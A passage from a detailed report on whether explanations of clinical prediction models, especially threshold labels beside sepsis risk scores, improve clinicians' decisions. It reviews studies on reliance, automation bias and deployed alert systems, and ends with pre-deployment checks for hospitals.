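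A single reading cannot show a trend, however it is displayed. A lactate of 2.3 suggests that the patient is improving if it was 4.1 three hours ago and worsening if it was 1.2, but it gets the label "supports" in both cases. The Australian intensive-care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed had asked for trends. But the difference between two readings is noisier than either reading. If the error in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.28, and only changes larger than about 0.55 fall outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. An upward arrow beside a rise from 1.9 to 2.1 would therefore be misleading.

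The last option is to keep the model continuous and use categories only for display, which avoids most of the statistical objections. *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019), a methods review, describes categories as useful for presenting data. Altman and Royston accept that labels such as "hypertensive" help in treating patients, but object to analysing the data in that form. However, as in NEURON, the clinicians' cut-off then does not affect the score.

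Developers can partly close this gap by deriving thresholds from the continuous model after training. *Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Identify Baseline Predictive Factors of Remission*, a study of a drug for Crohn's disease, did this with an additive model similar to an explainable boosting machine. The researchers set each threshold at the value where a covariate's contribution changed from neutral or lowering the risk to raising it. They note that standard clinical thresholds may fit less well once a model takes other covariates into account. When they replaced the curves with categories based on the new thresholds, the findings kept the same direction.

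Cut-offs obtained in this way describe the model, but they depend on its reference patient. In the original sepsis model, lactate starts to raise the score at 1.0 mmol/L only because the reference patient has a lactate of 1.0. If the reference were an average patient, the cut-off would be the average lactate. A doctor who saw "above the model's cut-off" could easily mistake a comparison with other patients for a sign of disease.

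The six stroke clinicians suggested running two models, which would let a hospital keep the continuous score and also offer an explanation in clinical categories. The two models would agree for many patients. But for the patient with a lactate of 6.0 in the first table, the original model gives a score of 50% and flags the patient, while the recoded model gives 10.9% and does not. If the hospital acts on the first model and explains its flags with the second, this patient's doctor will receive a flag with an explanation of a low score.

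## Do such explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still not help the doctor who reads it. When she sees threshold labels beside the invented patient's score of 0.375, she may like having them, understand the model better or believe that she does, or become more willing to act on its flags. She may also treat patients correctly more often than she would with the flag alone. Researchers have studied all of these effects, and often present a gain in any of them as a sign that explanations work. But patients benefit only if decisions improve, and gains in liking, understanding or reliance don't guarantee that.

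Reliance is easily mistaken for better decisions. Suppose a doctor working alone answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share d of cases, and the model does so in a share m. Whenever they disagree, she switches to the model's answer with probability w. Her accuracy is then

$$\text{accuracy} = d + w\,(m - d)$$

Suppose a clinician is right 70% of the time on her own and the model is right 80% of the time. If an explanation leads her to follow the model in 70% of cases instead of 50%, regardless of whether it is right, her accuracy rises from 75% to 77%. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the same change lowers her accuracy from 65% to 63%. A better explanation would make her follow correct advice more often than incorrect advice, and researchers can detect that only if some of the advice in their study is wrong.

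### Liking, understanding and agreement

Clinicians' ratings of explanations are the easiest evidence to collect. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report combining SHAP contributions with text from a language model increased their trust in a prediction about heart rhythm, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey collected opinions of the reports and did not test whether using the system would make the cardiologists' diagnoses more accurate.

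Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, ran a larger and more careful study. They recruited 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. Each participant looked at five synthetic patients whom a neural network had placed at high risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. For every patient, the participants saw three types of explanation in random order:

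- contributions, which showed how much each measurement had raised or lowered the risk
- a counterfactual, which showed how the measurements would have to change for the patient to drop out of the high-risk group
- a rule, which listed conditions that were enough to keep the patient in that group

Participants rated their agreement that each type of explanation increased their trust in the model, on a scale from -2 to +2. Contributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Contributions also came first for understanding the model and the explanation itself. About three quarters of participants preferred a short list of the main contributions to a full one, and nearly half wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

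Like threshold labels, the rules contain cut-offs. One rule required lactate above 1.4, inspired oxygen above 21%, respiratory rate above 20 and heart rate above 92. But no clinician chose these numbers. Software found them by searching for conditions that would keep the prediction unchanged. A lactate of 1.4 mmol/L is well within the normal resting range. The lower ratings for rules are therefore weak evidence of how clinicians would respond to their own cut-offs.

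Brown and colleagues also asked participants to rank the five measurements that mattered most, before and after each explanation. Contributions led to an average of 0.81 changes in the ranking, rules to 0.68 and counterfactuals to 0.54. These changes are better evidence of influence than ratings because they record something participants did, but they don't show whether the new rankings were better. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no opportunity to notice a mistake by the model.

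In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers showed cardiovascular staff several kinds of explanation, and the staff strongly supported SHAP. However, one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, and several found the axis labels unclear until someone explained them. Participants recommended adding lines for normal or threshold values, similar to the cut-offs the stroke clinicians had asked for. In a reanalysis of Dutch interviews, Mingels (2026) found that clinicians wanted guidance on how to act on an output, while AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures.

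In *Patient-Specific Explanations for Predictions of Clinical Outcomes*, one of the earliest clinical evaluations of LIME, Tajgardoon, Samayamuthu and colleagues (2019) used a stricter test than whether clinicians liked the explanations. They trained a model on data from 1,601 patients with pneumonia to predict death or severe complications. Pneumonia experts had chosen the cut-offs that turned 24 continuous measurements into categories. For each patient, LIME listed six covariates, with green bars for those that supported the prediction and red bars for those that contradicted it.

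Three physicians reviewed 40 cases and said whether they agreed with each entry. The researchers had fabricated the explanations in ten of the cases by replacing the names and values of the six highest-ranked covariates with those of the six lowest-ranked, while leaving the bars unchanged. The physicians knew that some explanations were fabricated but not which ones. A majority agreed with 78% of the real entries and 52% of the fabricated ones.

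The gap shows that the physicians could partly tell real explanations from false ones. But they still accepted about half of the false entries, even though they were working in a quiet setting and had been warned to expect some. A doctor on a busy ward would probably accept more. The model had also been right and very confident in all 40 cases, and the physicians knew what had happened to each patient. The experiment therefore measured whether explanations of correct predictions looked plausible. Later studies have added some wrong predictions, a decision for participants to make, and a group that sees the prediction without an explanation.

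### Reliance on the model

Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, made the first of these comparisons. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians how much blood to order before an operation in six written cases. Each doctor gave an answer, saw the model's recommendation in one of three forms, and answered again. The researchers measured how far the doctors moved towards the recommendation:

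$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{recommendation} - \text{first answer}}$$

A doctor who first orders two units, sees a recommendation of four and settles on three has a weight of advice of 0.5.

| What the doctor saw | Mean weight of advice | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The result alone | 0.50 | 60 |
| The result with SHAP | 0.61 | 69 |
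| The result with SHAP and a clinical explanation | 0.73 | 73 |

Trust and satisfaction rose in the same order. The clinical explanation put the result in terms doctors use, so this is good evidence that such terms make a recommendation more persuasive than contributions alone do. A weight of advice of 0.73 is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the doctors' first answers. The measure does not show whether a doctor recognised good advice or gave in to bad advice.

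A small Italian project suggests how large the second group might be. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten experienced clinicians assessed explanations from a system that decides whether patients with COVID-19 need to be in hospital. In a thesis on the project, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the system's advice 86% of the time, although it was correct in only 50% of the cases. If both figures refer to the same answers, clinicians followed at least 36 of every 50 wrong recommendations, or 72%. The project compared three kinds of explanation with one another, so it cannot show whether clinicians would have followed fewer wrong recommendations without any explanation.

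People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared several forms of AI advice with the Centor score, a short checklist of signs that many doctors know and professional bodies endorse. Participants rated two of the AI versions, including the one that showed contributions, as less trustworthy than the Centor score, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI's advice. The AI's advice was always correct in this study, so m was 1 in the formula above and any increase in agreement counted as an increase in accuracy.

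Rahman and colleagues studied what clinicians do when the alert is right but the explanation may be wrong. Their 14 participants, seven doctors and seven nurses, saw two patients for whom a tool had correctly predicted an early-warning alarm. Two explanation methods each listed three main contributions to the prediction. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that later set off the alarm at the top, while the second did not list it. For the other, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

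The discrepancies did not trouble the participants much. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and 12 saw an explanation as a reason to review the patient alongside everything else they knew. One senior nurse said she would take a trigger seriously even if the explanation was "not that great". This attitude is safe when the alert is correct, because the review will find a patient who is getting worse. The study had no false alerts, so it could not show whether a plausible explanation would lead the same clinicians to treat someone who was well.

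Their tolerance also raises doubt about how much the explanation contributed. If clinicians would respond in the same way whether it named the right vital sign or the wrong one, their response depends mostly on the alert. Some clinicians judged the explanations by how well they matched their own thinking, which is a test of plausibility. A neonatal specialist, for example, preferred one method because it fitted "my ground truth". Participants expected junior staff to benefit most from explanations, but junior staff may be the least able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

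### Correct decisions

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to make judgements that could be right or wrong. In China, 13 nephrology staff and students estimated the risk that patients on dialysis would die within a year, and three obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth. Each person assessed five cases with an ordinary digital record and five with AICare, a system that showed the predicted risk over time, the importance of each measurement and a summary written by a language model.

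With AICare, average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 and perceived workload fell from 47 to 42 out of 100. Both changes were statistically significant. The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight nephrology staff at one hospital.

| Group | Correct without AI | Correct with AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Five senior clinicians | 14 of 25 (56%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Three junior clinicians | 11 of 15 (73%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
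| All eight | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

None of these differences was significant, and the drop among junior clinicians amounts to two answers. Screen recordings give a possible reason to take the drop seriously. Senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as junior ones and more often compared the current data with the patient's history. Junior clinicians may have accepted more of what they saw, although the recordings covered only three junior clinicians. Because the study compared AICare with no AI, any benefit could have come from the prediction, the graphs or the explanation.

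To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to compare a prediction shown with the explanation to the same prediction shown alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study that did this with 35 neurosurgeons, who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the model. The last increase was not significant. Only eight of the review's studies (15.7%) were rated as having a low risk of bias.

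The best-known trial of this kind also included a model deliberately made inaccurate. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a University of Michigan team asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused real cases of acute respiratory failure. According to Michigan Engineering, the researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see an explanation with each AI decision. The explanations highlighted regions of the chest X-ray.

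Every participant saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a biased one. For example, the biased model might predict pneumonia because a patient was at least 80 years old. Its explanations then highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have helped participants notice the error.

| Model | Accuracy without AI | With the prediction | With the prediction and explanation |
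|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only about two of those points, which could easily be chance. The trial is strong evidence that this kind of explanation does not reliably protect clinicians from a bad model, but it is weaker evidence about lists of covariates. A highlighted region shows which part of the image influenced the model, but not what about that part mattered, whereas a list entry such as "aged 80 or over: raised the score" would have shown the bias in words.

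Later work has mostly confirmed that explanations add little accuracy to a prediction, but it has also found that their effect differs between people. In a study of sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations produced no significant gain beyond the prediction itself. Some participants performed worse with them, yet confidence rose. An average effect near zero can therefore include benefit for some people and harm for others. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin conditions. Explanations from a language model did not make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone, although their confidence matched their accuracy better.

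Both trials of Bayesian-network explanations described earlier used only cases that the model got right, and only the trial of INSITE found fewer new wrong diagnoses. Overall, the evidence suggests that explanations often increase confidence and reliance and sometimes help people use correct advice, but they have not been shown to help clinicians dependably reject incorrect advice.

### Can an explanation vouch for one decision?

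Some critics expected results like these. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that local explanations cannot assure a doctor that a particular decision is sound. The explanation may misrepresent a model that may itself be wrong about the patient, so a doctor who uses the explanation to check the prediction adds another possible source of error. Doctors also tend to fill in what the explanation leaves out, usually by assuming that the model used the same evidence they would have used.

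Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers examine a model across many cases, where errors in single explanations matter less. For individual patients, they would rely on thorough validation of the model. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, concentrate on methods that fit a second, simpler model to the original model's predictions, so the reasons come from a model that did not make the prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because the doctor feels that she understands the original model when she has only learned about the second. They want regulators to pay more attention to evidence that a system is safe and effective in use.

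Part of this criticism does not apply to logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine, because these models add up the contributions to calculate their predictions. The rest applies to every model, because even a perfectly faithful account of how the sepsis model reached 0.375 does not establish whether this patient has sepsis. Threshold labels that software produces by checking the chart are further from the model than any explanation Babic and colleagues criticise, because they are not fitted to its predictions.

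Defenders of local explanations can reply that doctors may use them for more than vouching for the decision, for example to find errors in the data. If someone enters the invented patient's lactate as 23 instead of 2.3, lactate's contribution in the original model jumps from +0.78 to +13.2. A doctor who sees that contribution at the top of the list will check the lactate value and correct it. A label with only "lactate: supports" would hide the mistake. Zhu and colleagues describe a real case in which a chief physician noticed that the written summary cited digestive disease although the record showed none. An obstetrician using the same system questioned how it had filled in missing values.

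An explanation can also direct a clinician's attention. Seven of the clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought explanations could help when clinicians are overloaded or prompt a safety check. One nephrology clinician in the AICare study normally concentrated on albumin and potassium, and said that the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had "opened up my thinking". But attention is limited, so pointing a doctor towards lactate may distract her from a wound that the model has no data on.

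Explanations might also help clinicians talk with patients. Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, start from patients' right to meaningful information about the logic behind a decision, which physicians could pass on only if they understood the model's output. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites work on blood clots in the lung, in which explanations highlighting a patient's own risk factors helped clinicians interpret the output and explain it to patients. The paper argues that this matters most in poorer countries, where a doctor often has no further test or specialist to consult.

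These replies make a reasonable case for showing explanations, but the evidence for them is mainly clinicians' opinions and single incidents. The replies also support a narrower claim than many displays imply. An explanation is useful if it helps a doctor notice a typing error, even if she should never treat it as proof that the remaining flags are correct.

### When familiar cut-offs support a wrong flag

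Threshold labels are particularly risky because doctors already trust the numbers in them. A hypothetical 60-year-old with no infection has had repeated doses of salbutamol for an asthma attack. The patient is breathing 28 times a minute, and the drug has raised the lactate to 3.1 mmol/L. All other values match the reference patient's. The original sepsis model gives log-odds of -3.0 + 1.44 + 1.26 = -0.30, a score of 0.43, and flags the patient.

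If normal values count as neutral, the display lists two covariates that support sepsis and none that contradict it, the same list that the patient in the running example gets. Both labels are correct by accepted cut-offs, but together they make a wrong flag look well founded. A panel could write an exception for salbutamol, but it cannot foresee every other reason for fast breathing and a raised lactate.

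The labels will agree with many false flags, because they use the same measurements as the model. Even if the model is well calibrated, most patients with a score of 0.375 do not have sepsis. Patients with the same recorded values get the same labels, whether or not they have sepsis. The doctor can tell these patients apart only with information that is not in the list, such as a source of infection, a drug chart or the patient's own account.

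Nobody has measured how often clinicians make this mistake with threshold labels, but studies of reliance give reasons to expect it. Doctors moved further towards a recommendation when Hur and colleagues added a clinical explanation to it. The familiar Centor score received higher trust ratings than AI advice with contributions. A junior doctor in the Australian interviews expected such tools' outputs to become bargaining chips between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. A cut-off from a well-known guideline would be especially persuasive in those negotiations.

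### When "contradicts" sits beside a correct flag

The labels could also lead a doctor to dismiss a correct flag. Suppose an 80-year-old with early sepsis normally has a systolic pressure of about 150 mmHg. The table uses the original model and the simplest labelling rule.

| Covariate | Patient's value | Contribution | Threshold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 26 | +1.20 | supports |
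| Lactate | 1.9 | +0.54 | contradicts |
| Age | 80 | +0.40 | none |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112 | +0.24 | contradicts |
| Temperature | 37.2 | +0.10 | contradicts |

The score is 0.37, so the model correctly flags the patient. A doctor who counts the labels finds one in favour of the flag and three against, although every value on the list raised the score. The cut-off for blood pressure also misses a fall of nearly 40 mmHg from the patient's usual level. If the doctor decides the flag is a false alarm, the display will have helped to delay treatment.

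Clinicians reject predictions when the reasons look wrong to them. In the AICare study, a chief physician distrusted the system because it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, where she thought conventional knowledge did not support it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that showing a model's reasoning can speed up the loss of trust as well as build it. Rejecting a prediction protects patients when the model is wrong, but clinicians may also reject correct predictions because the reasons look odd. The doctor at the bedside does not yet know whether the prediction is correct.

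Replacing most of the "contradicts" labels with "neutral" would reduce the risk but might not remove it, because people can treat a missing signal as a negative one. The clearest evidence of this comes from research on withholding predictions.

### Withholding a prediction or showing its record

If explanations do not help clinicians to spot wrong predictions, a hospital could try to withhold those predictions, an approach called selective prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested it with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026), again using patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

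The table shows clinicians' treatment decisions on the conditions for which the system had identified a potentially harmful prediction.

| Measure | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI, even though they had confirmed beforehand that the message was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, or that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily. A list that marks lactate "supports" and leaves another covariate blank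 could have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

The results are also close to a best case. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, and included a few correct ones, about 11% of those withheld. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, and would fail to withhold wrong predictions that had low uncertainty. Missed treatment, the kind of error that remained, is the more dangerous kind for sepsis. In an exploratory analysis, it rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two among those who had. Experience with the tools may therefore help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians.

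Another option is to show how the model has performed on similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) discusses a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing participants how the AI had performed on past cases like the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, whereas stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, while many studies of explanations have found that people report better understanding without making better decisions. The study's summary does not describe the participants as clinicians, so the result may not apply to clinicians on a ward.

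For the invented patient, such a display might read "of the last 40 flagged patients like this one, 15 had sepsis". The doctor would learn that most similar flags were false alarms, which she cannot learn from the labels or the contributions. But with only 40 patients, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 53%, and someone has to decide what "like this one" means. A hospital could use its covariate thresholds, grouping past patients by whether their lactate was above 2 and their respiratory rate at least 22. The patient with asthma would then fall into the same group, and the figure would still show the doctor that many patients in the group do not have sepsis.

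### No direct test of threshold labels

No published trial appears to have tested whether labels based on clinician-chosen cut-offs improve decisions about a model's flags. Several studies come close, but none separated the effect of the label from that of everything else on the screen. Tajgardoon and colleagues used expert cut-offs and showed each covariate as supporting or contradicting the prediction, but LIME determined the direction, and the physicians gave opinions rather than making treatment decisions. Brown and colleagues tested rules with software-derived cut-offs. In the maternal health study in Bangladesh, clinicians liked seeing thresholds, and Hur and colleagues found that a clinical explanation increased reliance.

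A label always comes with a measurement, so if a doctor makes better decisions after reading "lactate 2.3, supports", the improvement may come from seeing 2.3, which she could have read in the chart. A direct test would need to compare doctors who see only the flag, doctors who see the flag and the patient's values, and doctors who see the flag, the values and the labels. It would have to include some wrong flags, as well as some correct flags with "contradicts" or "neutral" labels.

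Such a trial would also have to be larger than most of the studies so far. Suppose clinicians act on 40% of false flags when they see only the values, and on 50% when they also see the labels. Researchers would need about 385 independent decisions on false flags in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if the same clinicians judged several patients. The accuracy comparison in the AICare study used 40 decisions in each condition.

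## What should be checked before a hospital displays these explanations?

No trial has tested threshold labels directly, so a hospital that wants to display them has to do much of the testing itself. It can learn from sepsis warning systems already in use, which show clinicians some form of explanation with each result.

### What deployed systems show

TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins, puts an icon beside a flagged patient's name. Clicking the icon opens a page, described in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022), that lists the patient's value for each measurement in the model and stars the most important ones. To choose the stars, the software replaces each value with the population average and ranks the values by how much the predicted risk changes. A star therefore doesn't show whether the value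 raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk.

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed TREWS at five hospitals for up to two years. It flagged 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits, including 82% of those with sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they judged. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a separate analysis of 6,877 patients with sepsis, in which adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and the cases they confirmed quickly may have been easier to recognise and treat.

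COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model at the University of California San Diego, alerts emergency nurses when they open a patient's chart and lists its "top reasons". *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared outcomes before and after its launch at two emergency departments. After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 10.3% before it and the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated improvement therefore depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in mortality.

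Clinicians order the Sepsis ImmunoScore as they would a laboratory test. For a patient with a suspected infection, it gives a probability of sepsis, one of four risk categories and the data that weighed most in the calculation. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) tested it on 6,027 patients in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. Its area under the ROC curve for sepsis was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for SOFA. The researchers, several of whom work for the test's maker, calculated the scores afterwards from stored blood and records. They therefore measured the score's accuracy, but not whether patients do better when doctors see the result.

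None of these studies compared the same alert with and without its explanation. Hospitals introduced the alerts together with staff training, new routines and closer attention to sepsis, any of which could have improved care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems across 18 studies, but it also evaluated whole systems rather than explanations alone.

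Interviews with 20 TREWS users suggest that the explanation may have played a small part. The clinicians did not think understanding the model's logic in an individual case would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at which measurements mattered most. They trusted the system because of their experience with it, recommendations from colleagues and evidence that it worked.

### How often alerts change what clinicians do

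A hospital should not assume that clinicians will act on a flag. Azamfirei and colleagues cite a study in which 30% of nurses and 9% of physicians and other prescribers said that a sepsis alert had changed the patient's management. The study surveyed 180 nurses and 107 prescribers about 362 alerts from a machine-learning system called EWS 2.0. An abstract from the same project, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, covers 247 alerts and reports 28% for nurses and 6% for prescribers.

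These percentages cover only the clinicians who replied, and depend on what they remembered and chose to report. According to the abstract, only 83 prescribers answered the first survey about the 247 alerts. A correct alert can also change nothing because the doctor has already begun treatment. Clinicians who found the alerts unhelpful complained that the alerts responded to irrelevant findings or to abnormalities staff already knew about.

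Later users of another system had similar complaints. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, 42 of 80 trainee doctors said both a sepsis alert and its accompanying advice tool were unhelpful. Of the 67 who found at least one unhelpful, 75% said patients who clearly did not have sepsis often triggered the tools. Adding labels to such alerts would give staff more to read without making the alerts more accurate.

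### Wording the display

Some TREWS users wrongly believed that the system checked whether measurements exceeded set thresholds, as their hospital's previous alert had done. Threshold labels would encourage the same mistake unless they appeared under a separate heading from the contributions.

Marking which values the model used is harder when the inputs vary between patients. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, for example, treats lactate as optional, so a hospital's own label for lactate could appear beside the score whether or not the model had used the result.

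Before launch, the hospital could briefly test whether clinicians understand the wording by showing them the invented patient's display and asking what would happen to the flag if the panel raised the lactate cut-off from 2 to 4 mmol/L. If many expect the flag to disappear, they have mistaken the labels for an explanation of the model.

### Trying the display on past patients

The hospital can then generate the labels and contributions for past patients and compare them. These patients should include some the model flagged correctly, some it flagged wrongly and some with sepsis whom it missed, because each group can reveal a different problem.

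Comparing false flags with correct ones shows whether the labels help a doctor recognise a mistake. Suppose two or more "supports" labels appear in 70% of correct flags and 65% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.65 = 1.08, so seeing those labels would raise a patient's estimated chance of sepsis from 37.5% to only 39%.

The hospital should look for correctly flagged patients whose explanations have no "supports" label. Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 TREWS alerts that clinicians had judged within three hours, all for patients with sepsis who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%), and they were more likely to do so when key symptoms were absent. Showing only "neutral" or "contradicts" labels could make such dismissals more common.

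Missed patients have no flag, so nobody would see a display for them. If many of them would have had several "supports" labels, the cut-offs contain information that the model is not using well. The hospital might then improve the model or check some unflagged patients separately.

The replay should use only the data available when the flag appeared. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the widely used Epic Sepsis Model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers excluded data recorded after clinicians suspected sepsis. The figure fell to 53% when they used only data recorded before anyone ordered a blood culture. Because doctors tend to order lactate for patients who already worry them, a replay that includes later results would make the labels look more useful than they would have been at the time.

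### Results for different groups of patients

A model can perform well on average but poorly for some patients. The ImmunoScore's area under the curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across seven hospitals, although all used the same model. Watson and colleagues also compared its accuracy by sex, age, and race or ethnicity.

The hospital also needs to check the labels by patient group, because a cut-off can work poorly for a group even when the score works well. The systolic cut-off that failed the 80-year-old in the earlier example may fail many other older patients. The hospital could compare age groups on how often patients with sepsis get a "supports" label and how often patients without sepsis get one.

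Such a check is less informative for small groups. If reviewers find no harmful label in 300 patients, the true rate could still be about 1%. If they find none in a subgroup of 30, the true rate in that subgroup could be almost 10%. A hospital may therefore need to combine its data with data from similar hospitals.

### Missing and old values

A model and a display can handle a missing test differently. If nobody had measured the invented patient's lactate, the software might have filled in the reference value of 1.0, and the score would then have been 0.216, too low for a flag. If a patient with no lactate result is flagged for other reasons, the display should say that lactate was not measured and that the model used a substitute value.

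Old results can cause a similar mismatch. The panel's lactate rule covers the six hours before the flag, but the model might still use a result from nine hours before it. The display would then show a contribution from lactate but no label. Printing the time of each result beside its value would let the doctor see why.

Some systems restrict the results they give when data are incomplete. The ImmunoScore needs at least 12 of its 22 inputs to give a valid result. COMPOSER marks a case "indeterminate" if it looks too unlike the patients in its training data, as Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*. A case may look unfamiliar because the record has errors or gaps. A hospital should check that its display does not show confident labels beside an indeterminate score.

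### Setting and recording a cut-off

Every threshold needs a source, a version number and an owner who can change it. Otherwise nobody can later tell which cut-off a doctor saw or why the hospital chose it. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed procedure in *ClinGuard*, a proposed system for checking the actions of AI assistants that coordinate care, for example by arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility.

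ClinGuard's example is a confidence cut-off. When software has to interpret free text in a patient's record, it must be sufficiently confident in its interpretation, or ClinGuard sends the case back for revision or to a person. A hospital would set the cut-off as follows:

1. Start at a cautious value, 0.9 in the example, and record what the system would have done without letting it act.
2. Collect at least a few hundred cases for each task and hospital unit.
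3. Have clinicians who did not design the task review a sample, with extra cases from near the cut-off. Keep a record of their disagreements, which may show that the rule is unclear.
4. Choose a value that balances unnecessary alerts against missed problems, and write down the reason.
5. Put it into use after a review. If staff override the system too often, return to silent running.
6. Repeat the work when the task, the hospital's policies or the AI model changes.

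The register then records the value, its permitted range, where it applies, the sample reviewed, why it was chosen, who approved it and when it was last recalibrated.

Most of this would also work for a lactate threshold, but step 3 is harder. Reviewers can decide whether software read a sentence correctly, but they can't tell whether a lactate of 2.3 should count as support just by deciding whether the patient had sepsis. The hospital would have to compare how common such values are in patients with and without sepsis, correcting for the extra cases near the cut-off, which make borderline values look more common than they are.

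Collecting enough cases may take time. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month across two emergency departments. Earlier work found that about 20% of its alerts were correct at the chosen sensitivity, so a month's alerts would include about 47 patients with sepsis. A single ward could need a year or more to collect that many.

Before a rule can block an action, ClinGuard also requires test cases where the rule must apply, cases where it must not, and cases where it must withhold judgement. The invented panel could write similar tests for its lactate label.

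| Test case | Correct display |
|---|---|
| Lactate 2.3, two hours old | supports |
| Lactate 1.9, two hours old | neutral |
| Lactate 2.3, two hours old, patient has cirrhosis | value without a label |
| Latest lactate nine hours old | not measured in the last 6 hours |

The hospital can rerun these tests whenever someone edits the rule. It can also apply the new version to stored cases and list every patient whose label would change.

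ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has not yet run in live care. Its developers planted faults in 1,000 proposed actions based on synthetic records, and the expected check caught 91% of them. They derived the fault types from the system's own rules, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would catch mistakes that nobody anticipated.

### Silent running and recorded disagreement

TREWS and COMPOSER both ran in the background before staff saw their alerts. In San Diego, physicians reviewed COMPOSER's output in real time, and the developers adjusted the algorithm in response. A background run can reveal problems that may not appear in past records, such as a result that reaches the display an hour late. It cannot show how clinicians will react, so the TREWS team then piloted the system with some users.

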